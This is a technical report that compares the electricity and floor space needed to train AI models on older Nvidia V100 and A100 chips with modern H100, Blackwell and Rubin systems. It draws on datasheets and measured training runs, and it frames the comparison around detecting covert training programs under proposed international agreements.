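# The electricity and floor space needed to match modern AI chips with V100s and A100s

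## The question and how a footprint is calculated

Nvidia released the V100 data center chip in 2017 and the A100 in 2020. Developers trained a generation of AI models on them before faster chips replaced them. Both do less computation per watt and per rack than the chips now on sale. A facility that uses them therefore needs more power, cooling equipment and building space, which together make up its footprint, to do the same work.

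The difference matters mostly because of proposals for international agreements to limit AI training. A state that joined such an agreement could break it by running a covert program, meaning AI training that it hides from the other parties. It might use V100s and A100s because nobody had counted them. The program would then need more electricity and space than it would with modern chips, and this larger footprint might reveal it. That depends on the footprint's signatures, which are the parts an outside observer can measure, such as heat, cooling units or load on the grid.

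### Why agreements would count chips

Training sets a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, by running large amounts of data through it. This work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so several proposals limit training FLOP rather than abilities.

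Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted one such agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

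Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot count FLOP from outside a building. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a leading model needs thousands of them. Very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips over looking for data centers, since a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000.

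*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no one has undeclared computing on a large scale. Chips that left the factory years ago make the second check harder because factory tracking does not cover them.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Old chips would therefore still matter even if new ones dwarfed them, which may happen soon. The throughput of Nvidia's data center chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed stock of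 old chips would become more useful to a covert program over time, at least until the chips wore out.

Most existing chips would enter the system because their owners declared them. Investigators would have to find the rest, and records are less complete for older chips. Scher and colleagues' plan relies partly on sales records from "the previous few years", which may not include a V100 sold in 2018. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI computing, starts its count of Nvidia's sales in 2022 because it reasons that a chip probably lasts three to six years. That is sensible for estimating the world's current computing power, but it leaves out nearly all V100s and the first year and a half of A100s. In another Epoch AI series, the V100's generation made up over 90% of Nvidia's installed computing power in late 2019 and early 2020.

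Records of newer chips are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. These gaps mean that a state could keep a hidden stock of V100s without it appearing in the records, but they are not evidence that any state does.

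### The chips and the unit of comparison

In this report, "legacy chips" means only the V100 and the A100. The V100, from Nvidia's Volta generation, was the company's main AI chip until 2020. The A100 first shipped in June 2020 and dominated Nvidia's AI sales until late 2022. The modern chips begin with the H100, which started shipping in late 2022 and became the standard chip in the years after ChatGPT's release. Blackwell followed in late 2024, and Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Nvidia scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for 2026.

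This report compares chips by their dense 16-bit throughput, which is their peak FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The dense figure excludes the doubled throughput that makers also quote for data in which many of the values are zero. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the comparison has to use the same number format for every chip. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and have since been moving to 8-bit, but the V100, the A100 and all the modern chips can train on 16-bit numbers.

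The H100's dense 16-bit throughput is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. An H100-equivalent is any set of hardware with the same total throughput. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

Other publications define the unit differently. Epoch AI now compares chips on 8-bit operations and uses the 16-bit figure for chips that lack them. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so an older chip without 8-bit hardware can get half the rating it would get in a 16-bit comparison.

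### An example: the 16-H100 rule

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. The draft defines a cluster as chips that are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second between their servers, or work together over any network.

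The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned 10^24. A lower limit would restrict more computing, but investigators would struggle to find clusters that small, and according to the draft, even clusters of 16 would probably be difficult to find. Other proposals are looser. Two of those compared by Koopmanschap and Barten begin regulation at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents.

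MIRI later added a memory limit because its original rule left a loophole. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could spread thousands of chips over many sites, keep each site under the original limit and train one model across them over the internet. The revised rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the evader's costs and forces them to use five times as many sites.

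The revised rule's memory limit is stricter for legacy chips than for the H100, because they have more memory relative to their speed. By throughput alone, 16 H100-equivalents is about 50 A100s or 126 V100s. But 16 of the 80-gigabyte A100s, or 40 of the 32-gigabyte V100s, already reach 1,280 gigabytes with only about 5 H100-equivalents of computing power. Applying the rule still depends on somebody knowing where the chips are.

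### The power formula

Epoch AI estimates the peak power of a computing facility by multiplying four numbers:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Power per chip is the thermal design power, the manufacturer's figure for roughly the most power a chip draws over a sustained period. For the H100, it is 700 watts.

Server overhead accounts for the rest of the computing equipment: ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.82, taken from the specifications of the DGX H100, Nvidia's own server with eight H100s. The eight chips draw 5.6 kilowatts, so the multiplier implies about 10.2 kilowatts for the whole machine. Multiplying the first three factors gives the IT power, which is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling.

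PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, a facility's total power divided by its IT power. A PUE of 1 would mean every watt went into computing. The excess over 1 is mostly cooling, plus losses in converting the electricity. Epoch AI takes its PUE values from a 2024 government-funded study of American data centers, which found an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023 and 1.43 for all data centers.

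With these values, one H100 accounts for 700 × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1,450 watts, and a thousand account for about 1.45 megawatts. The two multipliers multiply to 2.07, in line with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips.

The multipliers are less certain than the chip ratings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with an overhead of 2.03, also from the DGX H100, which raises every result by 12%. The paper acknowledges that using a single multiplier for all chips is a key limitation. This matters for this comparison because a V100 server may not spend the same share of its power on other components as an H100 server does.

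Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of AI facilities fell from 1.29 in 2017 to 1.10 in 2025. PUE depends mainly on the building and its cooling system, and a state could put old chips in a new building, so the V100's age alone does not justify giving it the higher figure.

The formula also gives peak power, while electricity bills and heat depend on what the machines draw from day to day. For supercomputers with both figures, Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was on average 1.5 times the average draw during a benchmark. They also compared their estimates with owners' reported power and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the estimates rank large and small machines well, but it is weaker evidence that the multipliers are right, since an error that inflated every estimate by the same percentage would leave the correlation unchanged.

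To compare old and new chips, one has to start from an amount of work instead of a number of chips. The number of chips a job needs is the required FLOP/s divided by what each chip delivers, and no chip delivers its full peak in training. Utilization is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. Putting this into the formula gives:

facility power = required FLOP/s ÷ (computation per watt × utilization) × server overhead × PUE

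Computation per watt, which people loosely call "FLOP per watt", is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its watts. The penalty for using legacy chips is their footprint divided by that of modern chips, so the required FLOP/s cancels out. If an old chip did a third as much computation per watt as a new one, with everything else equal, the facility would need three times the power. If the old chip also reached 30% utilization where the new one reached 40%, the facility would need four times the power.

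Calculating floor space also requires the rack density, which is the kilowatts of equipment in one rack. A megawatt of IT power fills 100 racks at 10 kilowatts each but only 10 racks at 100 kilowatts each. The floor space and power that legacy facilities need could therefore exceed those of modern facilities by quite different factors.

### Energy, power and time

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule. Computation per watt therefore determines how much energy a job takes, but not how quickly a facility draws it.

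Assuming for simplicity that H100s run at their full 16-bit peak, sixteen of them finish a job of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and draw 11.2 kilowatts, excluding overheads. Eight take 14.6 days and draw 5.6 kilowatts, so both setups use about 1,970 kilowatt-hours.

A covert program can make the same trade. If its chips do a third as much computation per watt as modern ones, it needs three times the energy for the same job, but it can keep its power at the level of a modern facility by taking three times as long. That might be acceptable for a job of a few weeks, but a two-year job would take six years.

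### Size, cost and visibility

The size of the penalty, its cost and whether anyone would see it are separate questions that need different evidence. The size is an engineering question that can mostly be settled with chip specifications, training records and evidence from real machine rooms. The cost depends on local electricity prices and on what the state already owns. A government with a warehouse of old A100s and spare generating capacity may find a threefold electricity bill small compared with the price of smuggled modern chips.

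A facility's visibility depends more on its absolute size and surroundings than on the ratio. By the formula, 16 H100s need about 23 kilowatts, and a threefold penalty would raise that to 70. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which the same penalty would raise to 18. Looking for an extra 47 kilowatts is a very different task from looking for an extra 12 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart add that many existing data centers already have enough power for a 6-megawatt cluster, so a high load alone would not show that a building held a secret one.

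## Manufacturers' specifications: computation per watt

Two terms in the power formula, computation per watt and server overhead, depend on the hardware. Nvidia publishes enough data on most of its chips to calculate both. The resulting penalty assumes that every chip runs at its rated speed and draws its rated power.

### How to read a datasheet

Nvidia's headline figures are not always comparable, because some assume sparse data and others dense. Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means sparse data. The dense figure is half as large. Nvidia also advertises its eight-chip DGX A100 server at 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is eight times the A100's sparse rating. The V100 has only a dense rating, so comparing it with a sparse Blackwell figure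 would make the V100's disadvantage look twice as large.

Another possible error is to use a chip's speed without its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI lists the V100 at 31 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers without its tensor cores and about 120 trillion with them. The higher figure is the right one for this comparison because such multiplications are most of the work in AI training.

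Finally, some 8-bit ratings are for operations on whole numbers, which do not count as FLOP. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second on whole numbers, according to Nvidia, but it has no 8-bit mode for numbers with a decimal point. The H100 introduced that mode, and Nvidia has since focused on it. In its datasheet for the new generation, Nvidia rates Rubin at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on numbers with a decimal point, but only 250 trillion on whole numbers, fewer than the A100.

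### The specifications

The table below gives throughput in trillion FLOP/s and computation per watt in trillion FLOP/s per watt. All figures are for dense computation. Where a cell has two values, the first is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 8-bit.

| Chip | 16-bit throughput | 8-bit throughput | Chip power | Per watt, chip | Complete system | Per watt, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
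| V100 | 125 | none | 300 W | 0.42 | DGX-2 server, 16 chips, 10 kW | 0.20 |
| A100 | 312 | none | 400 W | 0.78 | 8-chip server, 5.8–6.7 kW (estimate) | 0.37–0.43 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 W | 1.41 / 2.83 | DGX H100 server, 8 chips, 10.2 kW | 0.78 / 1.55 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,200 W | 2.08 / 4.17 | Rack, 72 chips, 120 kW | 1.50 / 3.00 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | – | – | Rack, 72 chips, 138–150 kW | 1.20–1.31 / 2.40–2.62 |
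| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 1,800 W | 2.22 / 9.72 | Rack, 72 chips, 190–230 kW (estimate) | 1.25–1.52 / 5.5–6.6 |

**V100.** Nvidia (2019) rates the version for multi-chip servers at 125 trillion FLOP/s and 300 watts, which is 0.42 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Nvidia (2018) rates the DGX-2, a complete server with 16 V100s, at 2,000 trillion FLOP/s and a maximum of 10 kilowatts, which is 0.20 trillion per watt, less than half the figure for the chip alone. The 16 chips account for 4.8 of the 10 kilowatts. The rest goes to two ordinary processors, the 12 switches that connect the chips, storage, fans and losses in the power supplies.

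The A100 delivers 0.78 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The table gives two estimates of the server's power, one multiplying the chips' 3.2 kilowatts by the overhead of the DGX H100 (1.82) and the other by that of the DGX-2 (2.08).

Nvidia sells the GB200 version of Blackwell in racks of 72. A rack does 180,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is half the figure Nvidia lists for sparse computation. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the rack's power as 120 kilowatts, so the rack does 1.5 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits and 3 trillion at 8 bits.

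Other figures for the GB200's power are higher because they count more equipment. Nvidia's reference design for buyers (2025) allows 1.2 megawatts for a unit of eight racks, or 150 kilowatts per rack. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 1.87 kilowatts per chip including a share of the cooling, or 135 kilowatts per rack. This is about what one would expect from a 120-kilowatt rack plus its cooling.

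Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in ordinary air-cooled servers. Nvidia's Blackwell datasheet (2025) lists the B200, the version for eight-chip servers, at 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and up to 1,000 watts. Its successor, the B300, has the same 16-bit rating, according to Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes. An eight-chip B300 server needs about 14.5 kilowatts, according to *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Yang, 2025), a set of slides by an Nvidia systems architect. The server therefore does 1.24 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, somewhat less than the GB200 rack.

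**GB300.** This rack followed the GB200 and is slightly less efficient at 16 and 8 bits, because it draws more power and Nvidia lists the same throughput for both racks in those formats. Yang gives two design ratings for eight racks, 1.1 and 1.2 megawatts, before adding 0.15 megawatts for storage, switches and management. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and 50% more throughput on 4-bit numbers.

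**Rubin.** The power figures are less certain than the throughput figures. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per chip in its datasheet's footnotes, for a four-chip version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says the rating has risen to 2,300 watts, which would cut the chip's 16-bit figure from 2.22 to 1.74 trillion FLOP/s per watt, below the GB200's. Nvidia has not published a power figure for the rack. The cloud company Spheron traces the widely repeated range of 190 to 230 kilowatts to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The server maker 2CRSi gives a similar range in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* and adds that an eight-chip Rubin server draws about 24 kilowatts, which gives 1.33 trillion FLOP/s per watt, within the rack's range of computation per watt.

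### The penalty on paper

The penalty in IT power is a modern system's computation per watt divided by a legacy system's. The next table uses legacy values of 0.20 for the V100 and 0.40 for the A100. The legacy chips always run in 16-bit, so "8-bit" refers only to the modern run.

| Modern system | V100 penalty, 16-bit | V100 penalty, 8-bit | A100 penalty, 16-bit | A100 penalty, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
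| H100 server | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| GB200 rack | 7.5 | 15 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| GB300 rack | 6.0–6.5 | 12–13 | 3.0–3.3 | 6.0–6.5 |
| Rubin rack | 6.3–7.6 | 27–33 | 3.1–3.8 | 14–17 |

The A100's penalty is about half the V100's in every case. A state with a choice of old chips would use A100s, so an investigator who assumed V100s would look for a facility about twice as large as the real one.

The penalties are larger for complete systems than for chips alone. By chip ratings, a V100 needs 5 times the power of a GB200 for the same 16-bit work, but by system ratings it needs 7.5 times. This is because the DGX-2's rated power is 2.08 times that of its chips, while the GB200 rack's is only 1.39 times. Using a single multiplier for all generations, as Epoch AI's formula does, therefore understates the V100's penalty by about a third.

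Some of this gap comes from how cooling power is counted. The fans in an air-cooled server count as IT power. In the GB200 rack, liquid cools the hottest parts, and the pumps and coolers outside the rack count toward PUE instead. Comparing the V100 with the air-cooled B300 server avoids most of this problem, and the B300 server delivers 6.2 times as much computation per watt.

An operator could also run old chips more efficiently by limiting their power. Nvidia's V100 datasheet describes a mode with up to 80% of the performance at half the power, which would raise the chip from 0.42 to 0.67 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The benefit to a whole server is smaller. If the other 5.2 kilowatts in a DGX-2 stayed the same, the server would do 1,600 trillion FLOP/s on 7.6 kilowatts, or 0.21 trillion per watt, only slightly better than at full power. Nvidia, however, promises up to 40% more computing from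 the same rack power. That would reduce a GB200 rack's advantage in computation per watt from a factor of 7.5 to 5.4, provided the GB200s still ran at full power. But modern chips have adjustable power limits too, so a fair comparison would remove some of the older chips' gain.

Nvidia's comparisons between generations give much larger ratios and are a poor guide to this penalty. The company advertises the GB200 rack as 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100, while the specifications give a factor of 1.9 at 16 bits. The advertised figure is a projection for one large model answering users in real time, a task on which H100s do very badly. For training, Nvidia projects that GB200s will be four times as fast as the same number of H100s, or about 2.3 times as fast per watt, since each GB200 draws 1.7 times as much power.

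### Shorter numbers

V100s need either 7.5 or 15 times as much power as a GB200 rack for the same amount of computation, depending only on the number format. A computer stores each number as a string of bits. Longer strings hold more precise numbers, but they take more memory and more work to process, according to Epoch AI's chip database. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, uses less energy per operation, and needs half as much data. Designers can therefore fit more of these circuits on a chip within the same power limit.

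On the H100 and the GB200, halving the number of bits doubles the throughput. Rubin's 8-bit rating is 4.4 times its 16-bit rating. Its 16-bit throughput per chip is 1.6 times the GB200's, but each chip also draws at least 1.5 times the power, so computation per watt has barely changed at 16 bits, though it has more than doubled at 8 bits.

Computation per watt at the chip rises 23-fold from the V100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 8 bits. Better 16-bit hardware accounts for a factor of 5.3, and the shorter format accounts for a factor of 4.4. From the H100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 8 bits, the gain is 6.9-fold, of which better 16-bit hardware contributes a factor of only 1.6.

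The V100 and A100 cannot get this gain because they have no circuits for multiplying 8-bit floating-point numbers. They can store numbers in this format to save memory, but have to convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

The penalty of 15 is an upper figure for the GB200 because it assumes that the modern run does all its arithmetic in 8 bits and that an 8-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one. If half the operations were 8-bit and half were 16-bit, the GB200 rack would average 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the penalty would be 10. Formats shorter than 8 bits would raise the penalty. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for 4-bit training, twice its 8-bit figure.

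The choice of format changes how old chips compare with modern ones, but a covert program would need the same facility and power for its V100s either way. The 8-bit penalty measures how much a state gives up by using old chips, while the 16-bit penalty compares the machines on equal terms.

### A 100-megawatt Rubin facility

Nvidia's newest figures are for an entire facility. Nvidia's Rubin page describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips that does 160 million trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 700 million trillion at 8 bits. Dividing by 100 megawatts gives 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits and 7 trillion at 8 bits.

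Both throughput figures are for dense computation, according to the footnotes. Each is exactly 40,000 times the full rating of one chip, so Nvidia has assumed that every chip runs at its peak.

The 100 megawatts appear to cover the whole site, including cooling. The footnote ties the figures to MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for managing a facility's power, which Nvidia describes as fitting up to 40% more chips "within the same site-power envelope". Another Nvidia description of MaxLPS lists cooling, power distribution, networking and storage among the things that use part of each megawatt before it reaches a chip.

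These two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The site has 2.5 kilowatts per chip for everything, including cooling, but the estimates of 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack imply 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip before cooling. The 40,000 chips therefore could not all draw full power at once. MaxLPS gets around this limit by moving power in real time from chips that are not using their share to those that need it, as Nvidia explains in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. That suits a site answering requests from many users, the use Nvidia emphasizes, but a single large training run keeps nearly all the chips busy at the same time and leaves less spare power to move.

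Removing the 40% gives a more cautious estimate. The site would then hold about 28,600 chips and have 3.5 kilowatts for each, which is enough for racks of 230 kilowatts plus about 10% for cooling and other losses. Its computation per watt would be 1.1 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 5 trillion at 8 bits.

The comparison must also include cooling for the V100 facility. A PUE of 1.14 lowers the DGX-2's performance from 0.20 to 0.175 trillion operations per second per watt. A V100 facility would then need 6.5 to 9 times as much power as the Rubin site for the same computation at 16 bits, and 29 to 40 times as much at 8 bits. The higher figures assume that Nvidia's count of 40,000 chips is correct. The V100 estimate leaves out the network and storage outside the servers, which would raise these ratios slightly.

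### Epoch AI's efficiency trends

Two published trends offer a quicker way to estimate these ratios. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers individual chips from several makers at 16 bits. It lists 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the H100, as in the table above, and 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers whole machines and finds that their energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 per year between 2019 and 2025, also at 16 bits. The paper calculates each machine's efficiency by dividing the combined peak throughput of its chips by the peak power of the facility, including cooling.

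The paper's method mostly rules out the explanation that the second trend is slower because cooling, switches and ordinary processors improve more slowly than AI chips. For machines without a reported power, the paper used one fixed overhead, which does not affect the growth rate. It also assumed that PUE improved by less than 5% per year, which would make whole machines improve slightly faster than their chips.

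A better explanation is that the chip trend tracks the most efficient designs available, while the supercomputer trend tracks what the owners of the ten fastest machines had installed. Those owners do not all switch to a new chip when it appears. The H100 came out in late 2022 but did not account for half of the total performance in the paper's data until July 2024. The difference may also be partly noise, since the 90% confidence interval for the supercomputer trend, 1.25 to 1.43, includes the chip trend's 1.40.

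Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly than either trend. From the V100 in mid-2017 to the GB200 in late 2024, computation per watt at 16 bits rose fivefold, or about 24% per year. Complete systems improved faster, by about 35% per year from the DGX-2 in 2018 to the GB200 rack, which is close to the supercomputer trend.

Small differences in an annual rate compound over the life of a V100. If computation per watt had improved by 40% a year from 2017 to 2026, V100s would need about 21 times as much power to match a 2026 chip at 16 bits. The manufacturers' specifications put the figure at 5.3 times for the Rubin chip and 6 to 8 times for the rack. An investigator who used the 40% trend to estimate the size of a hidden V100 facility would expect one about three times too large.

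### What peak ratings cannot show

A peak rating is calculated from the number of circuits in a chip and the speed of its clock. Nvidia notes in its description of the A100's design that the peak rates assume the boost clock, a speed that a chip may not be able to hold under a heavy load without exceeding its power limit. Nvidia sells the A100 as a 400-watt module and as a 250-watt plug-in card, and rates both at 312 trillion FLOP/s. These ratings imply that the card does 1.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt, 60% more than the module and nearly as much as an H100, but the card probably slows down under sustained work to stay within 250 watts.

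Power ratings are limits, and a machine usually draws less. The DGX-2's 10 kilowatts is a maximum, while the GB200 rack's 120 kilowatts may be closer to what it draws in normal use. If so, the rack's computation per watt is somewhat less than 7.5 times the DGX-2's.

Specifications also leave out utilization. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The old chips' specifications suggest some advantage in memory access. At peak speed, the V100 can read 7.2 bytes from memory for every thousand operations and the H100 only 3.4, so the H100 has to reuse each piece of data more often to stay busy. But a job needs about eight V100s for every H100, and more chips have to exchange more data over slower links. Only [training runs and benchmarks with measured speed and power](#) can show which effect is larger.

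## Measured training runs and benchmarks

Based on the ratings, V100s need 15 times as much power as a GB200 rack doing the same amount of computation in 8 bits, and A100s need 7.5 times as much. Records of real training runs suggest about 16 times as much for V100s, but only 3.6 to 5.3 times as much for A100s. The two V100 figures agree partly by coincidence, because two differences nearly cancel. In the best-documented large run, V100s reached a much smaller share of their peak speed than modern chips do, but they also drew far less than a V100 server's rated power.

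These comparisons are in useful FLOP per joule, which is the arithmetic a training run required divided by the electricity its computing equipment used. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) per token of training data (a word or piece of a word). Chips often do extra arithmetic, such as recalculating intermediate results they lacked the memory to store, but this does not count as useful.

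### GPT-3 on V100s

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 10,000 V100s in a Microsoft data center in 2020. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published the run's energy use from OpenAI's own measurements of speed, power and PUE. The run lasted 14.8 days and took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The servers drew an average of 330 watts per chip, including memory, fans, ordinary processors and network connections. With a PUE of 1.10, the total was 1,287 megawatt-hours. That total includes cooling, so the conversion removes it first:

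1,287 megawatt-hours ÷ 1.10 = 1,170 megawatt-hours of IT energy

1,170 megawatt-hours × 3.6 billion joules per megawatt-hour = 4.21 × 10^12 joules

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 4.21 × 10^12 joules = 7.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule

The result is 0.075 trillion FLOP per joule, or 37% of the 0.20 calculated from the DGX-2's ratings. Each chip averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, a utilization of 20%. Each chip also drew 330 watts, about half of the DGX-2's rated 625 watts per chip, which partly offset the low utilization.

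The 330 watts may be too low. It is only 10% above the V100's rating, while H100 servers in a similar job drew 37% more than their chips' ratings. If the V100 servers also drew 37% more, GPT-3's efficiency would fall to 0.06 trillion FLOP per joule.

Ratings can even rank chips in the wrong order. Patterson and colleagues compared the V100 with the TPU v3, a Google AI chip of the same period. The V100 was rated for 1.5 times as much computation per watt, but in measured training of large language models, the TPU did twice as much per watt as the V100.

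### BLOOM and LLaMA on A100s

The best-known energy figures for A100 training runs are calculated from the chip's rated power, not metered. BigScience, an international research workshop, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 A100s at a French public computing center. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) multiplied 1.08 million chip-hours by the rated 400 watts to estimate that the training used 433 megawatt-hours.

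Luccioni and colleagues also measured the power of the part of the cluster that trained BLOOM. It drew 27 kilowatts with the servers off, mostly for the network, storage and cooling. Turning the servers on added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, for a total of 200. They added the energy from the first two amounts over the length of the run to their 433 megawatt-hours, which brings the total to about 690. But the 433 is based on each chip's 400-watt rating, which already includes the power the chip draws when idle, so the total counts some of the electricity twice. Multiplying the measured 200 kilowatts by the length of the run gives about 565 megawatt-hours.

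The servers accounted for 173 of the 200 kilowatts, or 451 watts per chip. The usual figure for BLOOM's training data is 366 billion tokens, which implies 3.9 × 10^23 useful FLOP. On that basis, each chip averaged 99 trillion FLOP/s, a utilization of 32%, and the servers did 0.22 trillion FLOP per joule. Luccioni and colleagues observed that the chips were busy nearly 100% of the time, but a chip can be constantly busy while doing only a third of its rated arithmetic.

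Meta's LLaMA did better on the same chip. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained its largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens using 2,048 A100s. Each chip processed about 380 tokens per second, or 149 trillion FLOP/s, a utilization of 48%. Their energy figure of 449 megawatt-hours assumes 400 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.1, and leaves out the rest of the server. It probably also leaves out time lost to failures, since their count of chip-hours is almost exactly the number of tokens divided by each chip's speed. At BLOOM's 451 watts per chip, LLaMA would have done 0.33 trillion FLOP per joule.

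The difference between 32% and 48% shows how much depends on the software and the cluster. Meta's engineers rewrote part of the training code so that the chips stored the intermediate results that took the most computation, instead of recalculating them. They also had the chips exchange data while calculating.

The final run also accounts for only part of the electricity a project uses. Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used 2,638 megawatt-hours over five months to develop the LLaMA models, 3.4 times as much as the final runs of all four sizes combined.

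A100s can draw much less than 400 watts in training. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022) tracked a 6-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s for eight days and recorded 13.8 megawatt-hours, or 281 watts per chip. A much smaller model on eight V100s used only 128 watts per chip. Judging the chips' efficiency would also require the speed of these runs, because a chip waiting for data draws less power too.

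### H100 servers

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, times how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Most entries report only speed. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan et al., 2024) describes an extension that also measures energy. Operators log each server's power with its built-in sensors, measure or estimate the power of the network switches, and add everything up over the run. Only 12 of the paper's 1,841 results are for training, so an energy comparison across chip generations has to combine speed and power figures from different sources.

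The best power data for the H100 comes from Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*. They combined MLPerf logs from the company Sustainable Metal Cloud with measurements of one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Each server had eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts. The highest average power draw in any training run was 7.79 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating. Even a stress test of every processor in the Brookhaven server reached only 8.4 kilowatts.

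One MLPerf run trained a model of GPT-3's size on 64 servers for 57 minutes. It used 465 kilowatt-hours, and each server averaged 7.67 kilowatts, or 959 watts per chip, which is 1.37 times the chip's rated power. Epoch AI's formula uses a factor of 1.82, so it would overstate the IT power of such a run by a third.

The speed estimate has to rely on Nvidia's own figures. In its MLPerf results for 2025, Nvidia reported that a GB200 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as a chip of the H100's generation. Nvidia's *Performance Summary* lists 1,957 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200 in 8-bit training of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If the ratio of 2.2 also holds for that model, an H100 would reach about 890 trillion FLOP/s, or 45% of its 8-bit peak. Dividing by 959 watts gives 0.93 trillion FLOP per joule. This is a rough estimate, because it combines results from three different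 models.

### Blackwell

The GB200's 1,957 trillion FLOP/s is 39% of its 8-bit peak. At the rack's rated 120 kilowatts, or 1,667 watts per chip, it does 1.17 trillion FLOP per joule. Nvidia also lists a second result for the same model, 1,254 trillion FLOP/s, which would lower the efficiency to 0.75 trillion FLOP per joule.

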